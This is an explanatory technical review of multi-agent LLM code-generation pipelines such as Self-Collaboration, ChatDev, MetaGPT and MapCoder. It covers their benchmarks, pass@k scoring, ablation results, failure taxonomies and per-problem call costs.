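# Multi-Agent Pipelines for Code Generation: Role Splitting, Self-Debugging and Whether the Gains Hold Across Models

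## The task, the benchmarks and the simplest ways to prompt a model

Code generation is the automatic writing of a program from a description of what the program should do. Early systems derived programs from formal specifications, which are hard to write, so they were limited to narrow tasks (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents*). Large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text from vast collections of text, including open-source code, can work from a description in ordinary English. For simple exercises, one request is often enough. Since 2023, though, many researchers have built systems that call a model several times for one program, give it a different job in each call (planning, coding, testing) and often run the code in between. Experiments are needed to determine whether the extra calls produce better programs,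 and whether they do so for weak and strong models alike. The results depend a good deal on how researchers score the programs.

### One task and its tests

HumanEval, a set of Python exercises that OpenAI released in 2021, contains a task named `common`. The model receives the first line of a function, which gives its name and two inputs, and a docstring, a comment describing what the function does. The function must return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The docstring also gives examples, such as [2, 3] for the inputs [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2].

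Examples like this are the visible tests. A system may run its draft against them before it answers, since they are included in the task. The hidden tests decide the score. For `common`, they repeat the example above and add others, such as [4, 3, 2, 8] with an empty list, where the answer is an empty list. A program counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test, so one that fails a single test out of ten scores the same as one that crashes.

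A program can pass every test and still be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of `common`, written by ChatGPT, that sorts the elements shared by two lists and then converts them to a set to remove repeats. A Python set does not preserve order, but Python happens to list the set of 2, 3 and 4 in ascending order, so the program passed all the original tests. It failed when Liu and colleagues gave it [6, 8, 1] as both lists.

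### Prompts, agents and pipelines

The simplest method is direct prompting, which some papers call zero-shot prompting. The researcher gives the model the task and takes its first program. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before the program. For `common`, the reasoning might be to collect the elements of the first list that also occur in the second, remove duplicates and sort the rest. Both methods normally use a single model call, and the program is first run on the hidden tests.

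Chain-of-thought prompts vary a lot. *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used only the instruction "Let's think step by step" for its comparison. The coding prompt in *AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has the model clarify the problem, choose an algorithm and write pseudocode before writing the code. Chain-of-thought scores from two papers can therefore measure rather different things.

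The base model is the language model that a system calls, and the same system can run on different base models. An agent is one or more calls to a model, with its own instructions and context. Its role is the job those instructions give it, such as planner, coder or tester. A pipeline is the fixed order in which a system calls the roles, plus the rules for passing on outputs, looping back and stopping. A pipeline is homogeneous if every role uses the same base model.

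In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation*, a review of 114 studies, Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues (2026) describe the typical agent as a prompt-driven component with a defined role, responsibilities and constraints. Some agents don't use a model. One of AgentCoder's three agents is a Python script that runs tests, so the number of agents in a pipeline is a poor guide to how much work the model does.

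### The benchmarks

Islam, Ali and Parvez (2024) evaluated *MapCoder*, a four-agent pipeline, on eight benchmarks. Papers in this field use the same benchmark names, but the number of problems included under a name often differs.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Problems in the set | Average tests per problem | Problems that Islam and colleagues used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Single Python function | 164 | 7.7 | 164 |
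| HumanEval-ET | Same tasks, more tests | 164 | 108 | 164 |
| HumanEval+ (EvalPlus) | Same tasks, more tests | 164 | 764 | 164 |
| MBPP | Short Python function | 974 | 3 | 397 |
| MBPP-ET | MBPP tasks, more tests | varies by paper | 102 | 397 |
| APPS | Coding-site and contest problems | 10,000 (5,000 for testing) | 21.2 (test half) | 150 |
| CodeContests | Contest problems | 165 for testing | 9.4 hidden, 192.7 added | 156 |
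| xCodeEval | Contest problems, 11 languages | 7,514 (952 for testing) | about 50 | 106 |

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, along with OpenAI's Codex model. They wrote the problems by hand because their models trained on a large share of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories already held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. Once HumanEval was public, later models could train on its problems too. Newer work such as *ARIADNE* (2026) also includes LiveCodeBench, whose maintainers keep collecting newly released contest problems.

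Crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge wrote MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked them for a short problem statement, a solution and three tests per problem. The paper's prompt includes all three tests, and the same three score the program, so the original MBPP has no hidden tests. This is awkward for a pipeline that runs tests and repairs failures, because its prompt already contains the tests that will score it. To avoid this, Islam and colleagues took one test per problem from MBPP-ET, showed it to the pipeline as an example and left it out of the scoring.

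MBPP scores also depend on which problems a paper uses. Austin and colleagues set aside 500 for testing and hand-checked 426, fixing odd function signatures and ambiguous wording. The self-collaboration experiments used 427 verified problems, and *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) used 399. On 100 problems that exist in both raw and edited form, Austin and colleagues' model solved 63% of the raw versions and 79% of the edited ones. This gap, which came from edits to the wording, function signatures and tests, is a reason to distrust comparisons of MBPP scores across papers.

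The versions with more tests exist because of failures like the one in `common`. Dong, Ding and colleagues (2023) produced the tests behind HumanEval-ET and MBPP-ET for *CodeScore*. They inferred the type of input from the existing tests, enumerated more inputs of that type and ran the reference solution to get the expected outputs. For HumanEval+, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 30 difficult inputs per task, then altered these automatically, for example by adding 1 to a number or deleting a list item, to get 1,000 more. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, moved from below ChatGPT on the original tests (71.3% against 73.2%) to above it on the larger set (67.1% against 63.4%).

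Both methods take the expected outputs from a reference solution, so any mistake in that solution becomes a mistake in the tests. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions and rewrote them all. One defective solution, a date checker missing a pair of brackets, rejected 31 December 1999.

The contest sets are much harder. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced APPS, a set of problems from coding websites sorted into introductory, interview and competition levels. The average problem statement is 293 words long. Running all 5,000 test problems through a pipeline is expensive, so researchers test on samples of 150 or 300, and each new sample is a different benchmark.

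*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduced CodeContests alongside AlphaCode, DeepMind's contest-programming system. The test problems in CodeContests all appeared on Codeforces after the training data ended. A typical one, "Backspace", asks whether typing one string, with Backspace pressed in place of some of its letters, can produce a second string. The solver must find a method and write code that handles strings of up to 100,000 characters within two seconds. *xCodeEval* (Khan, Bari and colleagues, 2023) also draws on Codeforces and tests programs in 11 languages. The 106 problems that Islam and colleagues used match the size of its validation split.

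Li and colleagues measured how often wrong programs pass the benchmarks' tests. For each benchmark, they took 50 problems where a one-billion-parameter model had passed the tests and read one passing solution per problem. About 30% of the HumanEval solutions were wrong, and 60% of the APPS ones. For CodeContests, adding tests and removing poorly tested problems cut the rate from 62% to 4%, though 46% of the passing solutions were still either wrong or too slow. These rates are probably too high for a system that submits one program, because the model had between 200 and a million attempts per problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass. The CodeContests tests are still thin in places, and Khan and colleagues point out that 44 of the 165 test problems have no private tests from the original site.

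### Pass@k

The standard score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs from a model passes all the hidden tests. Drawing exactly k programs per problem and checking them gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n for each of the P problems, count the correct ones (c_i for problem i) and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

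The fraction inside the sum is the share of possible groups of k programs for problem i that contain no correct one. Dividing the sum by P averages this share over the problems, and subtracting the average from 1 gives the share of groups that contain at least one correct program.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 are correct. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 2 there are 45 possible pairs, 21 of which contain only wrong programs, so the result is 1 − 21/45, about 53%. For k = 5 it is 1 − 21/252, about 92%. If the benchmark has one other problem and the model never solves it, the averages are 15%, 27% and 46%. The simpler estimate 1 − (1 − 0.3)^k, which Chen and colleagues show is biased, gives 83% instead of 92% for the first problem at k = 5.

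Researchers report results at k = 1 for most code models, according to *PythonSaga* (2024), and nearly all pipeline papers do the same. Pass@k for a larger k assumes that someone who already knows the hidden tests can pick the good program out of the k, and a programmer asking for a function doesn't have that help. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100. A variant trained further on standalone functions reached 77.5% when the researchers used the hidden tests to pick from 100 programs, but only 44.5% when they submitted the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability.

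Researchers often compute pass@1 with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most likely next token and so produces one fixed program. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) still scores HumanEval+ this way. Pass@1 allows a pipeline one submission but doesn't limit the work behind it, so the pipeline may write a dozen drafts, test them on the visible examples and submit one. If it scores higher than a direct prompt that produces a single draft, part of the difference may come from having had more tries.

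### Three ways to state the same gain

Austin and colleagues report that their model solved 30% of a set of MBPP problems unaided and 65% after four turns of hints from a person. That is a rise of 35 percentage points, or a relative gain of 117%. They call it a 50% error reduction, since the failure rate fell from 70% to 35%. Error reduction is the new score minus the old score, divided by 100 minus the old score.

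If a method lifts a strong model from 90% to 95%, the error reduction is again 50%, but the rise is only 5 points and the relative gain is under 6%. Relative gains look large when the starting score is low, and papers on pipelines often quote them. Dong and colleagues report their self-collaboration results as relative improvements of 29.9% to 47.1%. MapCoder's 135.1% gain over direct prompting on CodeContests, with GPT-4, is a rise of 16.4 points that removes less than a fifth of the failures. Percentage points are the safest of the three measures for comparing papers, as long as the starting score is given too.

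These benchmarks are too small to reliably detect small differences between methods. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so each is worth 0.6 points and a lead of 2 points is three or four functions. If the tasks are a random draw from all similar exercises, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Each of the 106 xCodeEval problems is worth almost a full point.

### Why split the work

Researchers began dividing code generation among roles in 2023, chiefly by analogy with human programmers. Dong and colleagues argued that members of a team break a hard task into smaller ones and catch each other's errors. *MetaGPT* (2023) extended the analogy to a simulated software company. Training a separate model for each role would have been expensive, but by then a single chat model could act as analyst, coder or tester when instructed to.

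## Splitting the work among roles that pass documents: Self-Collaboration, ChatDev and MetaGPT

Self-Collaboration, ChatDev and MetaGPT all go from analysis or design to coding and then to testing. They differ in what one agent passes to the next. Agents in Self-Collaboration pass a plan or a test report, those in ChatDev pass the result of a conversation, and those in MetaGPT pass a document with fixed headings.

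### Self-Collaboration: a tester that runs nothing

Dong and colleagues built Self-Collaboration from three ChatGPT agents that act as analyst, coder and tester. Each starts with one instruction that describes the team, the agent's own role and the user's request. The analyst breaks the request into subtasks and writes a high-level plan. The coder writes a program from the plan. The tester reads the program and writes a report on its functionality, readability and maintainability, and the coder revises the program in response. All outputs go to a shared record called the blackboard, where each agent reads what the earlier stages produced. The cycle stops when the tester reports no remaining problems, or after four exchanges.

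The tester is a model call instructed to simulate testing, so its report is a prediction. In one HumanEval task, the coder's first draft converted a list to a set and back. The tester reported that this would delete repeated elements and could fail some edge cases, a bug that a careful person could also catch by reading the code. The coder removed the line, and the tester approved the second draft.

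Dong and colleagues tested what each role contributes by removing roles from the team and giving it HumanEval tasks with only the English description. The coder alone solved 45.1%. Adding the analyst raised that to 54.9%, adding the tester instead raised it to 56.8%, and the full team solved 63.5%. Most of this gain came from the first exchange, since a team limited to one exchange solved 60.4%.

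Dong and colleagues also ran each task's examples against the program and gave the tester the results. The score on HumanEval rose only from 63.5% to 64.6%, about two tasks, and the score on HumanEval-ET, which has more tests, fell from 51.9% to 50.0%. They suggest that the simulated tester already catches some of the mistakes that a real run would show. That is plausible for functions of a few lines, but less so for a program with several files. The tester also introduces errors, mostly by asking for extra exception handling that makes the revised program raise an error where the hidden test expects a returned value.

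Splitting the work into stages matters more than assigning job titles. Dong and colleagues' system scored 64.4% with role-playing in its instructions and 60.0% without it, with the analysis, coding and testing steps kept in both cases. They left four tasks out of this comparison, so the difference is about seven of the remaining 160.

### ChatDev: conversations in pairs

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides development into design, coding and testing, with separate steps for writing, completing, reviewing and running the code. The roles are a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. In each step, two agents exchange messages, one as instructor and the other as assistant, until they agree, two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged, or they have talked for ten rounds.

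Qian and colleagues pass only the result of each phase to the next, dropping the conversation so that later agents have less text to read. Later agents therefore never see reasons that came up in the discussion but were left out of the agreed result.

Models often write code that calls a missing library or leaves a function empty, and Qian and colleagues trace many such errors to vague instructions. In the later steps, they therefore have the assistant ask the instructor for details, such as the exact name of an external library, before it answers. They call this communicative dehallucination.

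Qian and colleagues tested ChatDev on their own 1,200 software descriptions, with GPT-3.5 as the base model. These programs have no hidden tests, so the quality score was the product of three measures: the share of programs with no placeholder code, the share that start without errors, and the similarity between the text of the request and the code. The full system scored 0.395, and it scored 0.309 without communicative dehallucination. Without the role descriptions in the prompts it scored 0.221, mostly because the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. The role descriptions also changed what the agents built. A programmer whose description mentioned a preference for graphical interfaces wrote graphical programs, while one without that preference wrote command-line programs.

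None of the three measures tests whether the software behaves correctly, so a Gomoku game that opens properly and contains no placeholders would score well even if it played by the wrong rules.

### One request through MetaGPT

MetaGPT has five roles, each with a name, a goal, constraints and sometimes a tool. For example, the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code. The worked example in *MetaGPT* starts from a one-line request for a Python program in which the user can draw an image. The requirements and design printed after it are instead for a colour meter that shows the red, green and blue values of the pixel under the mouse. This is probably a mistake in assembling the example, but the documents still show what each role writes.

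The product manager writes a product requirements document. It restates the request, sets goals (the values must update in real time as the meter moves), lists user stories such as wanting to select any colour on the screen, compares existing products such as Color Cop and ColorZilla, and ends with a pool of requirements.

The architect turns this into a system design. For the colour meter, the design uses Tkinter, Python's standard GUI toolkit, and Pillow to read pixels from the screen. It lists four files and includes two diagrams, which show the classes and the order in which they call one another. The document ends with a section for anything unclear, the only place where the architect could raise a question. Here the architect wrote that the requirement was clear.

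The project manager splits the design into tasks, one for each code file, and the engineer writes the files. The example file, `color_picker.py`, defines a button that opens a colour dialog, which suits the drawing program better than the meter. The quality engineer then writes unit tests, short programs that check one piece of code at a time. One checks that the starting colour is black, and another sets the colour to white and reads it back, but neither presses the button. The line that imports the class from `color_picker.py` is commented out, so the test file would fail if run on its own.

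The agents publish these documents to a shared message pool that every role can read, rather than sending them to each other directly. Each agent subscribes to messages based on its role, so the architect follows the product manager's documents and can ignore the quality engineer's. Subscriptions also set the order of work, because an agent starts only when all the documents it depends on have arrived.

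In early versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed the code by reading it and missed errors. In later versions, the engineer writes unit tests and runs them. If a test fails, the engineer compares the code with the requirements, the design and its record of earlier attempts, then revises the code and tries again, up to three times.

### What each part of MetaGPT adds

To measure the value of the roles, the MetaGPT paper tests smaller teams on two software tasks. It scores executability from 1 (the program doesn't work) to 4 (flawless) and counts the corrections a person had to make, each up to about three lines long.

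| Team | Lines of code | Cost | Human corrections | Executability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 83 | $0.92 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer, product manager | 112 | $1.06 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 143 | $1.20 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 205 | $1.25 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect, project manager | 191 | $1.39 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

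The full team cost about 50% more than the engineer alone and needed a quarter of the corrections. But the experiment used only two tasks, so one program scoring one grade higher can raise average executability by half a point. It did not test the quality engineer, or the architect without the product manager.

On larger samples, the loop of running the code and retrying raised the HumanEval score by 4.2 points to 85.9% (about seven more of the 164 tasks) and the MBPP score by 5.4 points to 87.7% (about 23 more of the 427). Without the loop, the HumanEval score was 81.7%, almost the same as the 81.2% the developers measured for a plain GPT-4 call after extracting the code from its answer. On single functions, the roles and documents seem to have added little by themselves.

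Running the code helped MetaGPT more than it helped Self-Collaboration. The two experiments differ in base model and in who wrote the tests, so they don't show how much running code helps in general.

### Seven small software projects

The MetaGPT paper also introduces SoftwareDev, a set of 70 requests for small applications. It compares MetaGPT with ChatDev on seven of them: five games (Flappy Bird, a tank battle, 2048, Snake and a brick breaker), an Excel viewer and a customer database. Graders gave MetaGPT an average executability of 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. People corrected MetaGPT's programs 0.83 times on average and ChatDev's 2.5 times. MetaGPT used more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 31,255 against 19,292, but it wrote 251 lines of code to ChatDev's 78. The paper therefore reports that MetaGPT used half as many tokens per line, a measure that favours long programs.

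Here the loop mainly saved human work. Without it, executability was already 3.67, but the number of human corrections was 2.25. The seven projects may also have been easier than the rest, since executability without the loop averaged 3.36 over all 70.

Qian and colleagues got the opposite ranking. On their 1,200 descriptions, MetaGPT scored 0.152 for quality against ChatDev's 0.395, and human judges preferred ChatDev's program in 88% of pairs. Each system won on the test its own team designed. The base model may explain some of the reversal. In a five-project trial, MetaGPT's executability fell from 3.8 with GPT-4 to 2.8 with GPT-3.5, the model that Qian and colleagues used.

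### Do documents reduce errors between agents?

MetaGPT attributes its results to the form of its messages. It compares free conversation between agents to the telephone game, in which a message changes a little each time someone repeats it. Agents that chat can also drift into small talk or repeat each other's instructions. Documents with required headings make each agent cover every point the next role needs, and subscriptions let agents receive only the text relevant to their role.

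The argument is reasonable, but MetaGPT's ablations don't test it. They vary the number of roles and whether the loop is included, but every version still uses documents. The comparison with ChatDev changes the roles, the prompts and the testing along with the message format. A direct test would keep MetaGPT's five roles and have them pass free text instead of documents.

Required formats also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025), which presents a common codebase for running multi-agent systems, examined the errors of AgentVerse, whose first step asks the model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B as the base model, formatting problems caused 22% to 57% of the errors, depending on the benchmark. The tasks were science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, so the rates may not carry over to code. But a weak model that can't follow a template could break a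 pipeline like MetaGPT's before the engineer role writes any code.

### Failures in 1,642 runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) analyses complete records of seven multi-agent systems at work, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. Six experts read about 150 records and drew up a list of failure types. Three annotators then refined the definitions until they agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set of 1,642 records, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human experts.

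| Category | Share of failures | Failure types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), breaking the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), leaving the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
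| Verification | 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

ChatDev failed to meet a stated requirement when asked for a Wordle game with a new word each day. It wrote a program with a fixed word list, and did so again when the request explicitly ruled one out. Its chess program compiled and went through review but had bugs when it ran, because no agent had checked it against the rules of chess.

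Cemri and colleagues compared MetaGPT and ChatDev on 100 programming tasks, using GPT-4o for both. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and in misalignment between agents, but 1.56 times as many in verification. They suggest that MetaGPT's fixed procedures keep agents to the specification, while ChatDev's separate review and testing phases catch more errors. These results appear to support having agents pass documents.

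The table uses their counts for two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B. It adds up the counts of the failure types in each category over 100 runs. A total can exceed 100 because one run can show several types.

| Category | Qwen, ChatDev | Qwen, MetaGPT | CodeLlama, ChatDev | CodeLlama, MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 230 | 51 | 361 | 304 |
| Misalignment between agents | 34 | 32 | 279 | 139 |
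| Verification | 29 | 130 | 161 | 137 |
| Total | 293 | 213 | 801 | 580 |

With Qwen, MetaGPT's advantage over ChatDev came almost entirely from moving on when a step or the whole task was finished. ChatDev's agents repeated finished steps in 96 runs and failed to recognise the end of the task in 94, against 35 and 3 for MetaGPT. However, MetaGPT stopped too early in 47 runs, against one for ChatDev. A pipeline that moves on once a document is complete is less likely to repeat steps, but more likely to stop before the work is finished.

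If the telephone-game argument is right, MetaGPT's agents should less often withhold information, ignore each other's input or fail to ask for clarification. With Qwen, these three failures appeared a total of 3 times for ChatDev and 16 times for MetaGPT, and with CodeLlama, 60 and 55 times. MetaGPT does better overall in these runs, but not at passing information between agents.

It is also unclear how much of MetaGPT's document system these runs used. Cemri and colleagues describe MetaGPT as a team with agents such as a coder and a verifier, and an agent in the log of one of their MetaGPT chess runs is called "SimpleCoder". If they ran a reduced team without the product manager and architect, their comparison is evidence about fixed workflows but only weak evidence about requirements documents.

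The failure labels are only loosely related to whether a run succeeds. In a separate sample, Cemri and colleagues found incorrect checks in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed ones. Failure to recognise when to stop appeared only in failed runs, at about 10% for both systems. A newer taxonomy, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), covers only multi-round runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same communication failures occur in runs that end in a correct answer.

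### Two attempts to fix ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues then tried to fix ChatDev without changing the base model. In one version, they rewrote the role prompts so that only a senior agent could end a conversation and the tester had to look for edge cases specific to the task. In another, they made the workflow a loop that ended when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the code satisfied every review, or when it reached a maximum number of rounds.

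| Version of ChatDev | 32 small programs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewritten prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| Review loop | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The review loop raised the number of successes on the small programs from 8 to 13 out of 32, and it solved about three more HumanEval tasks. Cemri and colleagues take these gains as evidence that many failures come from the system's design and that a better base model alone won't remove them. They also say the improvements are not substantial, since 19 programs still failed. In their counts for open models, changing the base model had a larger effect than changing the system. Switching from CodeLlama to Qwen cut the labelled failures by more than 60% in both ChatDev and MetaGPT, while switching from ChatDev to MetaGPT cut them by less than 30% with either model.

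## Planning before coding: how MapCoder works

Islam and colleagues built MapCoder for contest problems, where the solution fits in one file and the hard part is finding a method that is both correct and fast enough. Its planner therefore works on the algorithm, while the planning roles in MetaGPT describe the requirements, files and classes of a piece of software. MapCoder writes several plans, turns them into programs one at a time and stops at the first program that passes the visible tests.

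The separate planning step comes from Self-Planning, a 2023 method in which the model lists the steps of a solution and then writes code that follows them. According to *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), Self-Planning was inspired by chain-of-thought prompting, and many later methods try to get better plans by generating many and choosing among them. MapCoder is an early example of this approach.

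### The four roles

The retrieval agent is a single model call that generates k problems similar to the original, without looking anything up. For each, the model writes a description, a program to solve it and a plan, in that order so that it can base the plan on a finished solution. In the same reply, the model names the algorithm that the original problem needs, such as greedy search or dynamic programming, and writes a short tutorial on it. MapCoder never runs the example programs, so a wrong example passes to the next stage unnoticed.

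For each invented problem, the planning agent writes a separate plan for the real problem. Each call receives one invented problem with its plan, the tutorial, the real problem and its visible tests. Islam and colleagues kept the examples apart because some are more useful than others, and the model could overlook the good ones if a single prompt contained them all. The model then receives the real problem again with the finished plan, judges whether the plan is correct and gives a confidence score.

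The coding agent turns one plan into a program, and a script runs it on the visible tests. If the program fails, the debugging agent receives the problem, the plan, the program and the test report, and writes a corrected version. The debugging agent can check the code against the plan, but a wrong plan stays in the prompt for every repair.

### The loop

With k plans and up to t repairs per plan, MapCoder runs as follows:

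1. Ask for k example problems with programs and plans, plus an algorithm and a tutorial (1 call).
2. For each example, write a plan for the real problem (k calls) and score it (k calls).
3. Sort the plans by confidence, highest first.
4. Write a program from the top remaining plan (1 call) and run it on the visible tests. If it passes them all, submit it and stop.
5. If it fails, ask for a repair and run the new version. Repeat on the latest version until one passes or t repairs have failed.
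6. If no repair passes, return to step 4 with the next plan.
7. If every plan fails, submit the last program written.

If no program passes all the visible tests, MapCoder submits the last repaired program from the lowest-ranked plan (step 7), even if an earlier program passed more of those tests.

### One contest problem in the loop

In the CodeContests problem "Backspace", the task is to decide whether typing one string can produce another when some keystrokes are replaced with Backspace. The problem statement gives four examples: "ababa" can produce "ba", "aababa" can produce "ababa", "ababa" cannot produce "bb", and "aaa" cannot produce "aaaa". The run below is hypothetical and uses k = t = 3.

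In the retrieval call, the model names a greedy algorithm and generates three problems. The first is to check whether a string is a subsequence of another, meaning that its letters appear there in the same order, perhaps with gaps. The second is to compare two texts that contain backspace characters. The third is to check whether deleting letters from a long word can leave a short one, which is the subsequence problem again.

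The planning agent therefore produces two plans that scan both strings from the left and skip unmatched letters. Its third plan works from the right and skips two letters of the first string when the last letters differ, because pressing Backspace instead of typing a letter also removes the letter before it. The model assigns its highest confidence to one of the left-to-right plans, which are simpler, and ranks the right-to-left plan second.

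The left-to-right program answers yes for "ababa" and "bb" because two b's occur in order. The right answer is no, because pressing Backspace in place of the "a" between them deletes the first b. The debugging agent receives the failed example, but also the plan, which calls for a subsequence check, and its three repairs fail. MapCoder then moves to the right-to-left plan, whose program passes all four examples. The run takes 12 calls: 7 before any code, 4 on the failed plan and 1 on the successful one.

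A cleverer repair could have made the result worse. If the debugging agent had added a rule that both strings must end in the same letter, the program would have passed all four examples and MapCoder would have submitted it. But the rule wrongly rejects "abc" and "a", since typing a and b and then pressing Backspace in place of c leaves "a".

### How many calls a problem takes

The steps give the worst case directly. There is 1 retrieval call, there are 2k calls for plans and scores, and each plan can use 1 coding call and t repairs:

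$$1 + 2k + k(1 + t) = 1 + k(3 + t)$$

Islam and colleagues report using k = t = 5 on HumanEval, which allows at most 41 calls, and k = t = 3 elsewhere, which allows at most 19. The minimum is 2k + 2 calls, when the first program passes. The table compares these limits with the averages they report.

| Benchmark | Stated k and t | Fewest calls | Most calls | Average, ChatGPT | Average, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
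| HumanEval | 5 | 12 | 41 | 17 | 15 |
| MBPP | 3 | 8 | 19 | 12 | 8 |
| APPS | 3 | 8 | 19 | 21 | 19 |
| xCodeEval | 3 | 8 | 19 | 19 | 14 |
| CodeContests | 3 | 8 | 19 | 23 | 19 |

Two of ChatGPT's averages are above the maximum. Three other averages equal it, which would require nearly every problem to use every repair. The stated settings are therefore probably wrong for the contest sets, unless the counts include calls that MapCoder had to repeat. Three plans with five repairs each would allow up to 25 calls, which would fit all the contest averages.

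On HumanEval, MapCoder makes 11 calls before it has a program to test, about two thirds of its average total. It must write all five plans before it can rank them, so an easy task takes nearly as much planning as a hard one. Across all benchmarks and both models, MapCoder averaged 16.7 calls and about 21,000 tokens per problem, compared with one call and 640 tokens for direct prompting.

### What each role contributes

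Islam and colleagues removed roles from MapCoder and tested each version on HumanEval with ChatGPT.

| Retrieval | Planning | Debugging | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 80% |
| no | yes | yes | 76% |
| yes | no | yes | 70% |
| no | no | yes | 68% |
| yes | yes | no | 66% |
| yes | no | no | 62% |
| no | yes | no | 52% |

Removing the debugging agent lowers the score by 14 points, removing planning lowers it by 10 and removing retrieval lowers it by 4. Islam and colleagues probably tested these versions on 50 tasks, because every score in the table is an even whole number and no number of correct answers out of 164 tasks gives exactly 80%. If so, the drop from removing retrieval is two tasks. It is fairly safe to conclude that debugging matters more than retrieval, but the smaller differences are within the range of chance.

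Retrieval helps more when there is no debugging agent, raising the planning-only version's score from 52% to 66%. An invented example may help the model write a usable plan, while debugging can make up for a poor one.

Planning and retrieval do little by themselves. In *CODESIM*, a follow-up to MapCoder, Islam, Ali and Parvez (2025) report that ChatGPT scored 71.3% on HumanEval with a direct prompt, 70.7% with Self-Planning and 67.1% with analogical prompting, in which the model writes its own examples, a method that MapCoder's retrieval agent extends. GPT-4o scored 90.2%, 89.0% and 88.4% respectively. None of MapCoder's versions without debugging reached 71.3% either, though they were tested on a sample of 50 tasks that may have been harder than the full set. Plans seem to help mainly by giving the test-and-repair loop several different starting points.

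### More plans or more repairs

Islam and colleagues also varied k and t with ChatGPT.

| Repairs per plan (t) | HumanEval, 3 plans | HumanEval, 5 plans | HumanEval-ET, 3 plans | HumanEval-ET, 5 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.8% | 65.9% | 57.3% | 57.9% |
| 3 | 76.8% | 79.9% | 61.0% | 67.1% |
| 5 | 80.5% | 80.5% | 70.1% | 67.1% |

On HumanEval, allowing three repairs instead of none adds 14 points, whether there are three plans or five. Increasing the number of plans from three to five adds about 3 points with zero or three repairs, and nothing with five. On HumanEval-ET with five repairs, the extra plans lower the score by 3 points, or five tasks. The MapCoder paper concludes that performance rises with both settings, but the results support this better for repairs than for plans.

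The 70.1% in the table is also the HumanEval-ET score in the paper's main results. It comes from three plans and five repairs, which also fits the contest call counts. The stated settings would have given 61.0% or 67.1%.

The pattern reverses for smaller open models. *AdaCoder* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested MapCoder on six models with between 1.3 and 34 billion parameters. Extra repairs changed the scores little, and lowered them for CodeLlama-Python-13B. Going from one plan to five raised CodeLlama-Python-7B's score from 31.1% to 52.4%. A weak model may be better at writing a new program from a new plan than at finding the mistake in an existing program. The best split between plans and repairs therefore depends on the base model.

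### Why MapCoder refuses generated tests

MapCoder checks its code only against the visible tests, which average 2.82 per HumanEval task. Other pipelines have the model write additional tests. Islam and colleagues reject this because writing a correct test can be as hard as writing the program, and a wrong test leads the debugging agent to change correct code.

Their evidence comes from Reflexion, a 2023 method in which the model writes its own tests, then writes notes on why its program failed them. With GPT-4, Reflexion scored 91.0% on HumanEval, compared with 80.1% for direct prompting, but on MBPP it scored 78.3%, compared with 81.1%. Islam and colleagues attribute 8% of its HumanEval failures and 15% of its MBPP failures to wrong generated tests, so most of the failures had other causes.

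They also point out that Reflexion's HumanEval score fell by 26.3%, in relative terms, when ChatGPT replaced GPT-4. This is weak evidence against generated tests, since ChatGPT is worse at writing both programs and tests. MapCoder's score fell by 14% after the same swap, even though it uses no generated tests.

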